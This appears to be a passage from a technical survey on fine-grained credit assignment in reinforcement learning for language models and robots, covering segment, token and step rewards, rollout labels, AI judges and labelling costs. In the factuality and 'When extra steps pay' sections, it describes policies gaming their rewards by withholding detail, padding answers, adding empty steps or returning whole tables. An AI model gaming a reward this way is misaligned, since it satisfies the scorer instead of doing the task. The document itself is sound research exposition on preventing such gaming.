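When an answer's score is the average of its segment scores, adding the same constant to every segment score doesn't change the difference between two answers, even if they differ in length. But PPO maximises the sum of the segment scores, so adding 1 to each would make every extra segment worth another point. The scores therefore need rescaling before PPO training.

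Yin and colleagues found that typical scores also depend on where a segment falls in the answer. They fitted a mean and a standard deviation for each relative position $p$, which runs from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

$$\text{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \text{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma$$

The method then subtracts the mean for the segment's position from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation for that position. Suppose early segments average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and late ones average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. A raw score of 0.7 then becomes +1 early in the answer and −0.3 near the end. The method divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

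The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Unit scored | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.9% | 25.1% | 16.3% | 10.4% |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Text between punctuation marks | 25.6% | 32.8% | not tested | not tested |
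| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 23.8% | 26.0% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 25.1% | 30.4% |

Scoring segments worked best in every column, but finer scoring wasn't always better. On Arena-Hard, token scores did worse than whole-answer scores with Phi-3-mini and much better with Llama-3-8B. Yin and colleagues call the punctuation method "sentence" level, but it also splits text at commas and colons, so many of its pieces are shorter than a sentence.

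Two hybrid setups help show where the gain came from. When the segment model gave only one score per answer, Phi-3-mini reached 27.2% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The segment model was therefore no better at judging whole answers, and the benefit came from distributing the reward across segments during training. When an ordinary reward model scored segments instead, Phi-3-mini reached 14.4%, worse than before training.

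The rescaling mattered more than the choice of unit. With no rescaling, or with the same mean and standard deviation at every position, models trained with segment rewards scored between 17.3% and 20.3% on AlpacaEval, well below those trained with whole-answer rewards. A cutoff of 1.5 produced shorter segments and weaker results than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, where segments averaged about 10 to 22 tokens.

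### Error marks in translation

Professional translators evaluate translation software with a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which they highlight each error and record its type and severity. A minor error usually adds 1 penalty point, a major one 5, and a passage that fails to translate the source at all 25. Researchers can use these marks to compare fine and coarse labels on the same text.

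Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained translation models directly on such marks, using about 28,000 English-to-German and 31,000 Chinese-to-English translations. For an error span with severity $w$, training minimises

$$-|w|\log(1-p_{\text{span}})$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability of producing the whole span, the product of its token probabilities. The model can lower this product without penalising every token. Suppose it wrongly writes "disguise" as the tokens "dis" and "guise", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.99. Lowering the first to 0.05 cuts the probability of the span from about 0.40 to 0.05, and the model can go on completing "dis" correctly elsewhere. Training imitates correct text before the first error and ignores correct text after it, much like the labellers who stopped at the first wrong line of a maths solution.

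A coarse version of the method used the same translations but penalised the whole translation if it contained an error. On MetricX, an automatic measure where lower is better, the span version scored 2.88 and the coarse version 3.16 for English to German. For Chinese to English, they scored 3.97 and 3.99, which is not a significant difference.

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning with error marks predicted by a model called xCOMET in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They either rewarded each word according to the severity of its error or combined the same predictions into one reward per translation. English-to-German translations scored 88.3 on COMET22, another automatic measure, with word rewards and 87.1 with one reward per translation.

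Two professional translators also rated the results, this time against a system trained on xCOMET's ordinary overall score. On 200 shorter texts, neither system was clearly better. On a newer test set with longer passages, the system trained with word rewards scored 2.3 points higher out of 100, and its lead was larger for longer texts. This fits the idea that a single score becomes less informative as the text grows.

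The numbers attached to each severity mattered as much as the marks. For English to French, Ramos and colleagues used rewards of 0, −1, −5 and −25 for correct words and minor, major and critical errors. This gave a COMET22 score of 85.97, slightly below the 86.08 from using one score per translation. Changing the word rewards to 8, 4, 2 and 1 raised the COMET22 score to 87.17, but a measure of character overlap with a human translation fell from 67.6 to 60.1.

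### Tests on newer models

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected human marks on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Labellers took 419 seconds on average to choose between two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked spans they liked and disliked and gave reasons. Marking added only 9% to the time because they had already read the answers carefully. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so a missing mark doesn't necessarily mean disagreement.

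Llama then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and each revision became the preferred answer in a new training pair. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the ordinary choices. That gap corresponds to a win rate of about 73% for the first model (confidence interval 51% to 81%). Because the method also includes rewriting, the effect of the marks alone can't be determined from this experiment.

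Li and colleagues tested token labels without rewriting. A language model checked each claim against the source documents and located the wrong words. People checked 90 answers and found that 81% of the claims the model had flagged were unsupported. Their method, BALTO, gives each unsupported token −1 and divides an equal positive total evenly among the supported factual tokens. With three unsupported tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on financial questions.

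| Training signal | Answers with no unsupported claim | Informativeness, relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 100% |
| Whole answer, pass or fail | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| Whole answer, share of claims that are correct | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| Tokens, balanced as in BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Tokens, penalties only | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Tokens, +1 for every supported token | 49.6% | 77.4% |
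| Balanced tokens, with 20% of supported tokens mislabelled | 76.5% | 43.4% |

Training on whole-answer scores produced most of the improvement in accuracy. Balanced token labels added a little more and preserved more information, but unbalanced or inaccurate token labels did worse than whole-answer scores. The benefit of finer labels therefore depends on how well the labeller can locate an error. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, BALTO scored 37.3 on this test's combined measure of accuracy and informativeness, and the other training methods scored between 19.1 and 34.1. All of them scored below the untrained model, which scored 57.1.

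In a broader replication, however, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods, and none significantly outperformed the model without this training on their common benchmark. One of the five, FactAlign, combines sentence labels with whole-answer labels. Its released model improved on its starting point, but a version retrained without the original mix of general-purpose data did not, which suggests the data mattered at least as much as the sentence labels. The replication did not include BALTO. These recent tests all trained fairly small models on finer labels, so they don't show how much the strongest current models would gain.

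### Qualities that belong to the whole answer

The main objection to marking sentences is that some faults aren't located in any one sentence, such as a warning that a medical answer left out. Coherence can also depend on sentences far apart, as when an answer recommends a drug in its first paragraph and advises against it in its fourth. Wu and colleagues let labellers mark incoherent spans, but these made up only about 1% of the errors, so their results provide little evidence about coherence.

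Scoring only the truth of each claim can make answers worse. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a policy can increase its reward just by giving less detail. Three of the four claims in the Moon answer are true, so it scores 0.75. Keeping only its first sentence would raise the score to 1.

Mixed designs add a judgment of the whole. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, removing the completeness model cut the average completeness score from 0.27 to 0.12 and made the answers shorter. FactGRPO, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, uses the reward

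$$\frac{S}{1+T}+\lambda_{\text{len}}\log(1+S)+\lambda_{\text{llm}}\,J$$

where $T$ is the number of claims, $S$ the number with supporting evidence, and $J$ a language model's judgment of relevance. The $\lambda$ terms are weights. The first term alone gives the four-sentence Moon answer 0.6 and the one-sentence version 0.5, so the shortcut no longer pays. Deleting just the false sentence raises the reward to 0.75.

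This creates the opposite incentive, to pad an answer with easy facts. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies that their FactGRPO model wrote. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a small fixed penalty to every claim, so that doubtful additions are less likely to raise the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the truth of the claims with two other goals, covering the relevant facts and writing a coherent, readable answer. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), by contrast, rewards very long texts for their overall writing quality, length and format, and acknowledges that this doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy.

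People can judge both individual spans and the whole text in one sitting. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a protocol for evaluating translations, annotators mark errors and their severity, then rate the whole translation. The protocol was faster and cheaper than the full Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme, at the same quality, and didn't require specialist annotators.

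Designers who combine the judgments must still decide how much each one counts. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from 110 to 75 tokens. The shorter answers were more relevant but less complete, and they contained more factual errors. The completeness score is also given only at the end of the answer, so the training algorithm must still divide credit for it among the sentences.

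## Estimating step credit without step labels

Many episodes already come with a coarse label, such as a game's final score or whether a maths solution reached the right answer. Researchers have found several ways to turn these labels into credit for single steps without asking anyone to label the steps. Each method needs extra information, and the source of that information largely determines what kinds of errors the credit estimates contain.

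### Redistributing a known return

In games and control tasks, the extra information can come from other episodes. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network to read an episode one step at a time and predict the final return after each step. A step's new reward is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the true return. Suppose the laundry robot's owner gives a single point for a neatly folded shirt:

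| Event | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Robot picks up the shirt | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Robot smooths the sleeves | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Robot drops a corner | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Robot folds the shirt | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Owner gives 1 point | | +0.1 |

The new rewards add up to the owner's 1 point. Because the rewards match the owner's score in every episode, the best policy stays the same however poor the predictions are. Good predictions only make learning faster. If they are perfect, a step's reward already includes all its expected consequences, so the learner can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it.

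Poor predictions produce spurious rewards. If the predicted return rises from 0.6 to 0.7 for no good reason, the robot's last action gets a reward of 0.1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used an LSTM, a network with a memory, because its consecutive predictions tend to share the same error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. They also had to stop the network from giving all the credit to the last frame instead of the actions that led to it, which could happen because a picture of the folded shirt is enough to predict the return. Feeding the network the changes between frames makes this less likely.

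RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on three artificial tasks with long-delayed rewards. On 52 Atari games, PPO learned faster with RUDDER in 32 and reached a higher final score in 29. A split of 29 to 23 could easily be due to chance, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues report considerable gains in four games they selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling.

Simpler methods followed. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits step rewards to the episode total by least squares, and another that divides the total equally. A third, a compromise between the two, fits the total using a random selection of steps.

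RUDDER's guarantee requires the true return of every episode. A game provides this automatically, but people typically label only a small share of a policy's behaviour. A reward model would have to estimate the remaining returns, and its estimates would contain errors.

### Weighting the moments in a clip

When the label is a comparison of two clips, there is no total to redistribute. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the usual formula instead, so that some moments count for more than others. The score of a clip becomes

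$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, and the model learns them from the comparisons along with the rewards.

The researchers labelled the clips themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. The labelling took at most ten minutes for most tasks and one to two hours for the rest. The table gives average scores for policies trained on the same human labels, with the true reward for reference.

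| Tasks | Equal weights, one step at a time | Equal weights, with memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

In the maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot made the turn towards its goal or flipped over. That is encouraging, but the comparisons constrain only the product $w_t\hat r_t$. Halving a step's reward and doubling its weight (with small adjustments elsewhere) would fit the labels just as well. Kim and colleagues then discard the weights and train the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone, leaving the use of weights in policy training to future work. The table therefore shows that the whole design produces better rewards, but not that the weights assign credit to the right steps.

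### Finishing a solution many times

A computer can return to the middle of a text episode and try again, which is not possible with most robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this in *Math-Shepherd* to label reasoning steps automatically. A language model continues the solution $N$ times from the end of a step, and a program checks each final answer. The step's soft label is the share of correct answers. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels.

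Here is how the method might label the faulty solution of $2(x+1)-(x-3)=9$, with invented results for eight continuations per line:

| Line | Correct answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We need to solve $2(x+1)-(x-3)=9$ | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. Expanding gives $2x+2-(x-3)=9$ | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3. Removing the brackets gives $2x+2-x-3=9$ | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 4. Collecting terms gives $x-1=9$ | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
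| 5. So $x=10$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Line 3 contains the mistake, but its hard label is 1 because in three continuations the model reached $x=10$, substituted it into the equation, got 15 instead of 9, and went back to fix the sign. The hard labels therefore place the error two lines too late. The soft label falls to 0.375 at line 3, but a correct line in a difficult problem could get the same value.

If each of $N$ continuations has a chance $q$ of success, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. For $q=0.1$ this is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and nearly 100% with 64. Extra continuations therefore make hard labels more lenient, whether $q$ is low because the step is wrong or because the problem is hard. *Math-Shepherd* reports this effect in a comparison with 160 steps that its researchers marked by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human marks on 86% of steps with four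 continuations and on fewer with more continuations, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human marks. The model that wrote the continuations had also trained on the questions in this test, and the labels became markedly worse when the researchers removed those questions from its training data.

The labels were still useful. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and a reward after each step raised its score from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model instead, the scores were about two points lower, at 81.8% and 31.3%. Producing the step labels took computing time instead of human marking. A ten-line solution needs 80 continuations, and the data set had about 440,000 solutions.

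Rollout labels also need different handling from human ones. Lightman and colleagues could score a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores, but a low rollout score may only mean that the model was too weak to finish. A different team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), found in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* that with soft labels, using the highest step score beat using the lowest by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points on GSM8K across three models, but with hard labels the lowest did better by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

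### Rollouts, AI judges and people compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much the source of step labels matters. They trained three 7-billion-parameter reward models. Two used the same 860,000 solutions, with labels from rollouts for one and from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step for the other. The third used about 264,000 samples from PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels.

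The main test was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if the model does well on both faulty and sound solutions. The columns run from school problems to olympiad problems, except for the last, which shows how often each reward model picked a right answer from eight attempts, averaged over seven sets of problems.

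| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection, with less than a third of the data. This advantage carried over to olympiad problems, even though the labels covered only MATH. The top two rows are easier to compare because only their labels differ. The human labels were for other solutions, which OpenAI had selected because they contained convincing mistakes, so that selection may explain some of the human labels' lead.

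The last column reverses the order, though the gaps are small and a plain majority vote got 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Choosing such a solution counts as a success, so a reward model that correctly gives it a low score does worse on this test. A developer who tests reward models only on how well they pick answers could conclude that rollout labels are as good as human ones.

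Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak rollout labels to the fact that a rollout estimates the value of a position, whereas the label should show whether the step was correct. Chess annotators make a similar distinction, using separate symbols for positions and moves. Consistent with this explanation, they found that models trained on rollouts chose answers best when the last step's score was used for the whole solution, since the last value estimate already takes the earlier steps into account.

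The two automatic methods make different mistakes, so the team kept only the solutions where they agreed on the location of the error. About 40% remained, and a model trained on them matched the AI judge's results on ProcessBench. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger data set built this way had an F1 score of 73.5, compared with 56.5 from human labels. For problems with an answer key, automatic labels can therefore produce better results than human step labels.

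### Rewarding the change

A step's credit can be the change in the success rate instead of the rate itself. In the worked example, lines 2 to 5 get 0, −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, so the sign error gets the largest penalty. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a process reward should measure this change, and that a separate model, called the prover, should generate the continuations.

The choice of prover matters because some provers can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If the policy fails from every point in a hard problem, its success rate stays at 0 after either kind of step. The rate of a prover that always recovers likewise stays at 1. A prover of middling ability might have its success rate fall from 0.6 to 0.2 at the mistake. Using a separate prover fits Jia and colleagues' proof that any policy's advantages can serve as process rewards. *Rewarding Progress* reports that searching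 for solutions with a verifier trained to predict progress was over 8% more accurate than searching with outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

Estimates of a change in success rate are noisy. When the success rate is near one half, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. A real drop of 0.25 would often go unnoticed.

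Taking fewer and larger steps reduces the cost. Segment Policy Optimization, a 2025 method by Guo and colleagues, estimates success rates by rollouts only at the boundaries between segments. Every token in segment $k$ then gets the advantage

$$\hat A_k=\hat V(s_{k+1})-\hat V(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the text before segment $k$. For a 2,000-token answer, eight continuations per token would mean 16,000 continuations, while ten segments need about 80. One version places the boundaries according to where the policy was unsure of its next token, on the view that little is decided elsewhere. These estimates go straight into the policy update, so there is no learned step scorer to exploit, but the computer has to keep producing fresh rollouts throughout training. Within a segment, good and bad tokens still share the same credit.

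### Step scores from models trained on outcomes

Rollouts are unnecessary if a model trained only on final answers already contains step scores. Implicit process rewards rest on a piece of algebra. The outcome reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

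where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises this score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. Because the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, every token gets its own term at no extra cost. A token whose probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 contributes $+0.69\beta$, and one that falls from 0.2 to 0.05 contributes $-1.39\beta$. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025, uses these terms as rewards and keeps updating $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's latest answers.

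The terms add up exactly to the total, but the labels constrain only that total, so the low terms need not fall on the mistake, and in practice they often don't. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained an implicit reward model on 197,000 labelled solutions. It got an F1 score of 41.5 on ProcessBench, a test of error-finding, and was slightly better than a majority vote at choosing among eight answers (68.8% against 67.8%). PRIME, however, is meant for training policies, and roughly right credit may be enough for that.

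In Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, the model reasons in writing about a solution, marks each step, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward depends only on the verdict, but GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole response, including the step marks. If careful checking leads to better verdicts, training strengthens the checking too.

With 3,200 labelled solutions, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 when prompted to judge the steps, with no special training. In a shorter run with a related model, F1 rose by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 when it output just the labels.

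Fan and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

$D$ is whether the solution is right, $R$ is what the model has worked out before it starts writing, and $P_e$ is how often the model's verdict is wrong. The $H$ terms measure uncertainty in bits. The first is how hard the verdict is to guess in advance, the second comes from wrong verdicts, and the third is what remains unknown about the outcome once every step is marked. The bound supports the general idea but is weak, because a right-or-wrong outcome carries at most 1 bit, while finding the first error among ten lines can take 3.3 bits. The evidence that TIPS locates errors comes from the experiments.

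The method worked less well on agent tasks, such as searching the web or serving a customer, where accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the same model. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, and then no step is clearly wrong. Models may also learn shortcuts. One older model's verdicts kept improving, while its step marks improved briefly and then got worse.

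### Judges for long agent tasks

Many agent tasks have no answer key, so *DRACO* has a judge, GPT-5.4, write a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each task after seeing the policy's attempts. The judge then marks each attempt against the list and names the steps responsible for each verdict. An attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ fails gets a reward of $(p-f)/(p+f)$, which GRPO turns into an advantage $A$.

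The new part is how that advantage reaches the steps. Step $j$ has a quality $Q_j$, the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. Its weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A$ is positive and $1-Q_j$ if $A$ is negative. Each token in the step then gets

$$a_j=A\,\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps. Take a failed attempt with $A=-1$ and three steps of 100 tokens, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary GRPO gives every token −1. DRACO gives the three steps 0, −1 and −2 per token, so the total stays at −300. A good step in a failed attempt escapes punishment, but the rule never lets it earn a reward.

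The ablations used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code. The table shows the share of tasks Qwen3.6-27B completed.

| Training signal | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| AppWorld's own tests, one score per attempt | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed criteria, one score per attempt | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed criteria, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% |
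| New criteria for each task, one score per attempt | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| New criteria for each task, step credit | 85.3% | 61.5% |

Step credit improved results by two to three points when the criteria were specific to the task. With fixed criteria, it made little difference on normal tasks and slightly worsened results on harder ones, probably because a general criterion seldom points to a particular step. The differences are small, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs. Random rewards alone reached 74.0% on the normal tasks, so almost a third of DRACO's gain there needed no information about quality.

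In *DRACO*, letting the policy judge its own attempts cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316, and the policy still scored 81.1% on normal tasks. When it judged with a single call and no extended reasoning, it was lenient, passing 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed. The paper acknowledges that better results don't prove that the right steps received credit, and nobody compared the verdicts with human ones.

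When a model's steps are database queries, they can be scored without a judge. In *Every Step Counts*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by running trial SQL queries before committing to a final one. An invalid or repeated query scores 0. Any other query scores 1 plus the share of the correct answer's cells that appear in its result, so a query that finds three of four cells scores 1.75. The method combines these scores with the final result, which counts slightly less for earlier steps.

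With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method answered 68.5% of questions correctly on the BIRD benchmark, compared with 66.2% for GRPO. Accuracy was 66.0% using only the final result, spread over the steps, and 67.4% using only the query scores for the trial steps. In this experiment, spreading the final result over the steps did not improve on GRPO by itself, and the gain depended on new information about each step.

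A query that returns the entire table gets the maximum score of 2, because its output contains every correct cell. Dai and colleagues accepted this loophole because penalising extra cells discouraged useful exploration and gave worse results.

### When extra steps pay

Loopholes become more serious when training adds up the step scores, since a policy can then earn more by writing more. Suppose a process reward model scores lines between 0 and 1:

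| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Five sound lines at 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus five empty remarks at 0.98 | 9.65 | 0.95 |
| Nine sound lines at 0.95 and a fatal error at 0.10 | 8.65 | 0.10 |

By the sum, the padded solution is twice as good as the concise one, and even the wrong solution beats it. Cheng and colleagues proposed a fix in *Stop Summation* (2025), which is to replace the sum of the scores still to come with their minimum:

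$$G_t=\min(r_t,r_{t+1},\dots,r_n)$$

Empty remarks then add nothing to the return, and a fatal error lowers the return of every step up to and including it. In the experiments, training on the sum collapsed early, while training on the minimum remained usable. However, a solution with fewer lines has fewer chances of a low score, so a policy trained on the minimum may learn to write almost nothing. Checking the final answers to some of the problems counters this.

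Padding an episode with extra steps can increase its total reward only if nothing fixes that total. RUDDER's rewards must add up to the true return, and DRACO redistributes a fixed amount. When each step's reward is the change in a value estimate, as in potential-based shaping, the changes over a detour that ends where it began cancel out, so the detour gains nothing. A network that predicts each change directly lacks this protection because its errors may not cancel.

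A policy can outgrow its reward model even when the total is fixed. *Math-Shepherd* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with step rewards. Before that training, the reward model picked the right answer on MATH more often than a majority vote did. Afterward, it was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the vote. The paper suggests retraining the policy and the reward model in turns, which would also require new rollouts each time.

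### What people still have to provide

None of these methods needs people to mark every step, but each depends on something that people made or have to check.

| Method | Source of step credit | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | Changes in predicted return | A score for every episode, or a rule that computes one |
| Preference Transformer | Rewards and weights learned from clips | Comparisons of clips |
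| Rollouts, progress and segment estimates | Fresh attempts from partial solutions | Problems with answer keys |
| Implicit rewards and TIPS | Models trained on outcomes | Right-or-wrong labels, usually from answer keys |
| DRACO | An AI judge | Task instructions and checks on the judge |
| Query scores | Overlap with the correct result | A correct query for every question |

Rollouts also require the system to be able to return to the same situation. A language model can restart from line 3 any number of times, but somebody would have to put a half-folded shirt back in exactly the same position eight times for every step.

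Checking a sample of automatic labels takes far less human work than labelling every step by hand. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels were 86% accurate on 160 hand-marked steps, give or take about five points. That is precise enough to show that the labels are usable, but not to choose between two methods a couple of points apart. Zhang and colleagues later found that rollout labels do well on school problems but fail on olympiad ones, a weakness that a sample from GSM8K couldn't have revealed. People therefore need to check steps from the hardest tasks on which developers plan to use the labels.

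## Choosing a level for a fixed amount of labelling time

A labeller paid for five hours could judge a few whole episodes or thousands of short clips. Comparing these options requires estimating how long each kind of label takes and how often it is wrong.

### What a label costs

A simple model of labelling time is

$$T=n\,(g+w\,\ell+d)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $g$ the time needed to grasp the situation, $\ell$ the number of steps watched for each label, $w$ the time per step, and $d$ the time needed to decide. For very short clips, $g$ and $d$ make up most of the cost, which is why Christiano and colleagues found that shortening them further saved no time. For long episodes, nearly all the time goes on watching.

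*Beyond Labels* (2026) gives some support for a linear model. When people selected or ranked items from sets of different sizes, their response times rose roughly linearly with set size. The rise was steeper for ranking, and times varied a lot between questions.

Waiting can take more time than any of these terms. In the *RIME* (2024) experiments, each person spent about 5 minutes comparing clips of a simulated hopping robot, but the session lasted about 20 minutes because the labeller had to wait while the robot trained. A project that pays people for the whole session should count the waiting in $T$.

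Errors reduce what a label is worth. If a two-way answer is wrong with probability $e$, it carries at most $1-H_b(e)$ bits of information, so the most that a labeller can provide per second is

$$\frac{1-H_b(e)}{g+w\,\ell+d},\qquad H_b(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

An answer that is always right carries up to 1 bit. The maximum falls to 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10% and to 0.12 bits at 30%. People make more errors when two clips are hard to tell apart, so shorter clips can save time but still provide less information per second. *Beyond Labels* chooses questions by a similar measure, expected information per second of response time.

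### Equal labels, equal viewing, equal time

Experiments that compare levels have to hold some quantity constant, and the choice of quantity can decide which level performs best. Equal numbers of labels favour longer pieces, because each label covers more behaviour. If the number of steps watched is held equal instead, shorter pieces have the advantage because they get more labels and the time spent understanding each new situation isn't counted. Only a comparison at equal labelling time includes every term in the cost model.

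| Held equal | Where | Level it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Single frames against clips in Christiano and colleagues; simulated clips in Knox and colleagues | Longer pieces |
| Steps watched | Assmus and colleagues; one experiment by Taranovic and colleagues | Shorter pieces |
| Episodes or solutions | Du and colleagues; the small-scale comparison by Lightman and colleagues | Single steps |
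| Human time, approximately | Wu and colleagues | Neither |

Longer pieces don't always work better when the number of labels is equal, though. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks, with 10,000 labels of each kind. Ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations covered segments of up to 50 steps, while descriptions and comparisons of descriptions covered single steps. The single-step kinds generally produced the best policies, and descriptions were also more robust when the researchers added noise.

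The simulated descriptions contained more information than a person could provide, so this result is a weaker case for labelling steps than it looks. The researchers sorted the recorded steps into 10,000 groups of similar steps and labelled the average step of each group with the group's average true reward. There were up to 500,000 recorded steps, so each label summarised up to about 50 of them on average. A human labeller would have to score an averaged position and movement that may never have occurred. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect from people, and the experiment can't show how well it would work if every kind of feedback were given the same amount of human time.

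*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a time budget, with the learner asking questions until the person's total response time reaches a limit. That work is about choosing questions, but the same stopping rule would suit a comparison of feedback levels.

### What five hours buys

Five hours is 18,000 seconds. The calculation below assumes that:

- a comparison of two 1.5-second clips takes 4 seconds, in the middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues measured;
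- a comparison of two single frames also takes 4 seconds;
- one-minute episodes play in full, one after the other, and deciding takes no extra time;
- video runs at 30 frames per second, and nobody takes a break, waits or gives a label that the project later discards.

| Items compared | Answers in five hours | Behaviour shown | Time needed to show five hours of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 4,500 | 5 minutes | 300 hours |
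| 1.5-second clips | 4,500 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| One-minute episodes | 150 | 5 hours | 5 hours |

A study that compares levels of feedback at an equal number of steps watched can be misleading. As the last column shows, it would give single frames 60 times as much human time as whole episodes.

Frames take as long to compare as clips but are usually less useful. Suppose one clip's total reward is 3 higher than another's, with the difference spread evenly over 45 frames. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse clip about 5% of the time. If they see only one frame from each clip, the difference is about 0.07 and they choose wrongly 48% of the time. Real rewards often come in bursts, and a frame of the robot dropping a shirt is easy to judge, so the gap in usefulness between frames and clips is usually smaller than in this example.

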